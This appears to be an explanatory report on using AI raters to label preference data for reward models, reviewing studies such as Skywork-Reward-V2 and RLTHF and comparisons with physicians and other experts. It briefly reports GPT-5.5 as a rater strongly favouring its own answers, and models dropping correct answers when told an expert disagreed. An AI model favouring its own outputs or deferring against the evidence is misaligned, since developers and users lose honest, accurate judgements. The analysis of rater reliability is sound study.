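Developers can spend less on human judgements by giving some of the work to AI raters. An AI rater can label pairs of responses by itself, label them after seeing examples that people have checked, or help a human rater who makes the final choice.

### AI raters on their own

AI raters are easiest to trust when they have something to check a response against. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had four models answer 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using passages that sometimes lacked the answer. An AI rater labelled whether each of the 2,400 responses attempted an answer, kept to the passages, reached the right conclusion and included the necessary qualifications. A fixed rule turned these labels into 1,220 preference pairs. For example,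 it ranked a refusal above an answer if the passages didn't contain the information.

Experts had written the questions and the reference answers, so the AI rater didn't have to work out the law itself. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from other AI raters' labels, 91.7 percent kept the same preferred response and only 1.2 percent reversed. The labels therefore depend little on which model gives them, but the models could still make the same mistakes. Franzone and colleagues say that agreement among AI raters doesn't replace validation by legal experts.

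Most prompts have no reference answer, and AI raters have biases of their own. *Ideation Arena* (2026) tested eleven AI raters on 500 comparisons of research proposals, showing them each pair in both orders. Ten gave the same verdict on overall quality in both orders between 70.6 and 92.5 percent of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 45.0 percent of the time. A developer can easily catch this order bias by asking about every pair in both orders. A preference for a certain style of writing is harder to catch, because swapping the order doesn't reveal it.

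### Human examples as a guide

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a small number of human judgements to guide a very large number of AI judgements. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to find out which existing labels to trust.

The researchers began with about a million pairs. A language model described each pair, noting the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was and what a user would want. It also wrote a guideline for judging each pair. Fewer than 20 trained raters, including some of the paper's authors, corrected these descriptions and labelled some of the pairs. AI raters labelled others. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones.

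The test showed where the reward model needed more data. For each human-labelled pair, the researchers retrieved up to k similar pairs for the AI raters to label next:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

The number of similar pairs added depended on the probability that the reward model gave to the correct label. A wrong prediction added eight pairs, a correct one at 60 percent added four, and a correct one at 95 percent added one. Before judging each new pair, the AI raters saw up to eight similar pairs labelled by humans, and several models voted. If the reward model had preferred the false reassurance about ibuprofen, this process would have found more questions like it, perhaps about other drug combinations, and shown the AI raters the human verdict on ibuprofen as an example.

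After eight rounds, the researchers filtered the remaining pairs without further human labelling. They trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They kept an existing label if it matched the preference of this model and of either the AI raters or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. This left 26 million pairs.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on those pairs beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks in the paper, with an average score of 85.8. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were backwards. But Liu and colleagues didn't check the reversed pool closely, and they warn that not every discarded pair was wrong.

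In an experiment on the first round, filtering the data with AI raters alone improved the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, whereas human filtering improved it by 2.3. Human-labelled examples made the AI raters' work more useful, by 0.9 points. People clearly mattered a great deal in this project, but the results don't set a limit on what AI raters can do in late 2026, because the researchers couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models of 2025 on so many pairs.

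### Agreement with labels that AI helped to make

Liu and colleagues also labelled their human-verified pairs again by four methods and measured how often each matched the original human labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI raters alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI raters and people combined | 87% | 77% |
| AI raters and people combined, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

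AI raters trailed unaided people by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones. Combining AI raters and people improved on unaided people by 6 points on objective pairs but by only 1 on subjective ones. This makes sense if AI is more useful for checking facts than for identifying what people like.

The 93 and 84 percent in the table measure how often the combined methods agree with the original labels, which may be wrong. The people who made those labels had search engines, chatbots and guidelines written by a language model. If they got a false fact from a chatbot, an AI rater that made the same mistake would match their label, and an unaided person who knew better would appear wrong. The examples in the last row also came from the human-verified set, so the models could learn the habits of the people who made it, good or bad.

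A developer who chooses a method by its agreement with a reference set can pick the less accurate one if the reference set contains errors. Suppose the reference set has the wrong label on 10 pairs in 100. One method makes the same 10 mistakes and 2 more, so it agrees with the reference on 98 pairs but is right on only 88. Another makes 5 mistakes, none of them on those 10 pairs, so it is right on 95 but agrees with the reference on only 85.

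Pairs with provable answers and labels from experts who worked without AI avoid this problem. The improvement on several benchmarks is better evidence for the Skywork method than the agreement table, because some of those benchmarks check answers against known solutions.

### When AI tools help people

Unlike the paid raters whose contracts forbid AI, Skywork's raters could ask chatbots for help, but they had to make the final decision themselves. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a model to run any code.

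The researchers compared three ways of working. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average score from 71.0 to 71.4. Those who also saw the model-written description and guideline raised it to 72.1, and those who could use all the tools raised it to 74.2. The same raters worked in all three ways, using a different set of pairs for each. Before the experiment, the three sets had given scores within 0.6 points of one another, so differences between them could explain the 0.4-point gain but almost certainly don't explain the 3.2-point gain.

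This is good evidence that tools improve labels, at least when researchers judge the labels by the reward model trained on them. It doesn't show which tool helped, because raters got search, code execution and chatbots at the same time. It also doesn't show whether raters noticed errors in the chatbots' advice. To save time, Skywork also had models mark responses to objective questions as correct or incorrect before the raters saw them, and a rater in a hurry could easily accept a wrong verdict.

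Raters' labels can improve with AI help even if the raters are only deferring to the AI. Suppose an AI verdict is right on 90 pairs in 100, and a rater working alone is right on 80. A rater who accepts every verdict improves to 90 without contributing anything. A rater who overrules half of the wrong verdicts but also a tenth of the right ones corrects 5 pairs and gets 9 others wrong, ending up with 86. That is better than the rater would do alone, but the developer would get more accurate labels by using the AI alone.

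A developer could measure how often raters accept wrong AI verdicts or critiques by planting some among the real ones. Some raters should record a choice before they see the AI's verdict or critique, so that the developer can count how many wrong choices they then correct and how many correct choices they reverse.

Models can defer to people too. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) reports that five models answered medical questions correctly 87.3 percent of the time, but only 79.3 percent after being told that an expert disagreed. Four other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, lost three to five points in medicine, science and law. A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore collect the human and AI judgements before either rater sees the other's.

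### Sending people the doubtful pairs

Instead of having a person check every AI label, a developer can try to predict which labels are wrong. *RLTHF* starts with AI labels for the whole dataset and trains a reward model on them. It then ranks the pairs by this gap:

gap = r(response the AI rater chose) − r(response the AI rater rejected)

A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern the reward model learned from the other labels, and a large negative gap means that the label contradicts it. A gap near zero means that the model scores the two responses about equally. The researchers keep the labels with the largest positive gaps and reverse the ones with the most negative gaps. People judge the pairs in between, starting with those whose labels seem most likely to be wrong, and the researchers repeat the process with the corrected labels.

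On HH-RLHF and a set of summaries, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6 to 7 percent of the human labels. At that rate, people would judge 6,000 to 7,000 pairs in a project with 100,000.

Like Cleanlab, this method can miss a mistake that appears consistently in the labels. If the AI rater always prefers confident medical answers, a pair in which a false reassurance beats a careful warning will have a large positive gap, so its label will be trusted. *RLTHF* has people check a sample of the trusted labels, but the sample is less than 0.1 percent of the data, or under 100 pairs in this example. That is enough to discover that the AI rater has misunderstood the task, but probably not that it is wrong about one drug. Developers should also have people check a larger random sample, with extra pairs from subjects where errors do the most harm.

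Routing can also involve more than one kind of AI rater. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for online shopping data that chooses between a quick model answer, a slower answer with reasoning, and human review. Its labels follow written rules, so mistakes are easier to identify than they are with preferences. A router for preference data might send a pair to a person because the AI rater is likely to err or because people are likely to disagree, though one human label is enough only in the first case.

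### Comparisons in expert fields

Recent comparisons show that AI raters can identify the best system and still rank the others badly. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers to 620 clinical questions within their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, and from three general models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The general models then judged the same pairs without being told which system had written each answer.

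The AI raters generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. The table shows how closely their full rankings matched the physicians', averaged over five criteria such as accuracy and completeness. Kendall's tau runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The last column converts tau, ignoring ties, into the share of system pairs that both rankings order the same way.

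| AI rater | Kendall's tau | Same order as physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |
| Panel of AI raters | −0.067 | 47% |

GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last. Pooling the AI raters didn't solve the problem, and the panel did worse than Gemini or Claude alone.

With only four systems, one swap in the ranking changes tau a lot, and the physicians rated Gemini and Claude almost equally accurate. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, which may have favoured its answers. The physicians may also have favoured longer answers, since every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter, so a preference for length could explain some of the disagreement, although longer answers may also have left out less.

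The same AI rater can agree with experts much more in one field than in another. *Before the Action* (2026) compared an AI rater's ranking of 16 models with rankings based on 1,500 expert judgements. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.97 in financial analysis but 0.53 in biomedical science, and the researchers don't claim to know why. The top three models matched in both fields, so the AI rater would have been good enough for choosing the best model. But a reward model also has to score mediocre responses correctly.

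An AI rater sometimes agrees with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 chose the same research report as an individual expert 68 percent of the time, while two experts chose the same one 58 percent of the time. If each pair of reports had a right answer and experts erred independently, 58 percent agreement would mean that each expert was right 70 percent of the time, so even a perfect AI rater would match them only 70 percent of the time. But the experiment used just ten pairs of reports, and the 95 percent interval for GPT-5.5's agreement rate runs from 54 to 80 percent.

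*HREF*, an older comparison, covers more kinds of task. The best automatic method for each task matched the majority verdict of three people 69.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.0 percent for a fourth person. The lead was largest for rewriting (75.4 to 69.9 percent) and summarising (68.0 to 63.4). People were slightly ahead on classification and on reasoning about numbers, even though answers to these tasks are easier to check. The experiment measured agreement with the majority, not correctness, so on an open-ended task a method that predicts average taste can score higher than a person judging by their own taste. The researchers also chose the best method for each task from the same results, which inflates the overall figure.

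Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on 75.4 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 78.0 percent of harmlessness comparisons. The harmlessness figure for RewardBench was higher, at 89.1 percent, but that benchmark tests only whether a response refuses or is harmful. Zhou and colleagues also included choices between two harmless responses. Both studies used models from 2024, and current AI raters might do better.

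### Facts and wishes

The strongest reason to keep human raters is that the preferences being measured are people's own. An AI rater can predict whether someone with high blood pressure would rather answer a question about their tablets or read a list of drug classes, but only people can show whether the prediction is right. Such predictions may be wrong for many people, since the models in Zhang and colleagues' survey covered less than half of people's range of values.

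Taking a majority vote of several AI raters can't make up for this. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for how people feel about advertising in chatbot responses, a majority vote of eight AI raters did worse than a single small model trained on human preferences. An AI rater can also be consistent without agreeing closely with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small AI raters whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel.

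Many comparisons have a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is asking, such as whether a program works or a proof is valid, and human raters often lack the knowledge to judge them. Liu and colleagues found models more efficient and reliable than their human raters on mathematics and code. They also report results for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on JudgeBench, a benchmark of response pairs with provable answers. The model chose the correct response in every coding pair and 89.8 percent of reasoning pairs, but in only 67.5 percent of pairs that tested knowledge.

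That is a good argument for giving AI raters most comparisons of code and mathematics, preferably with tests to run. The argument is weaker for medical facts, where an AI rater needs a reliable source just as a person does. For the ibuprofen pair, a model given the NHS's advice could reject the false claim. People should then choose between accurate responses, because that choice depends on what the user would find helpful.

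### The remaining human share

In Skywork's paper, Liu and colleagues say that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs, or less than 2 percent. The real share may be much lower, because they also say that the team produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months. That comes to about 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than half a percent. Each label cost between 10 and 70 cents.

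Fewer than 20 people chose the examples used to guide the AI raters and to train the reward model that filtered everything else, so any taste they shared could have affected millions of labels. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that following set guidelines for each pair may miss minority preferences.

The 2026 documents from Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and OpenAI don't give comparable figures. A percentage would be hard to interpret anyway without knowing how the human labels were used. Suppose people label 2 percent of the pairs. If those labels only check the AI raters, a developer can find errors but may not correct them. If the developer also uses them to choose which AI labels to keep, as at Skywork, people's judgements shape the whole dataset.
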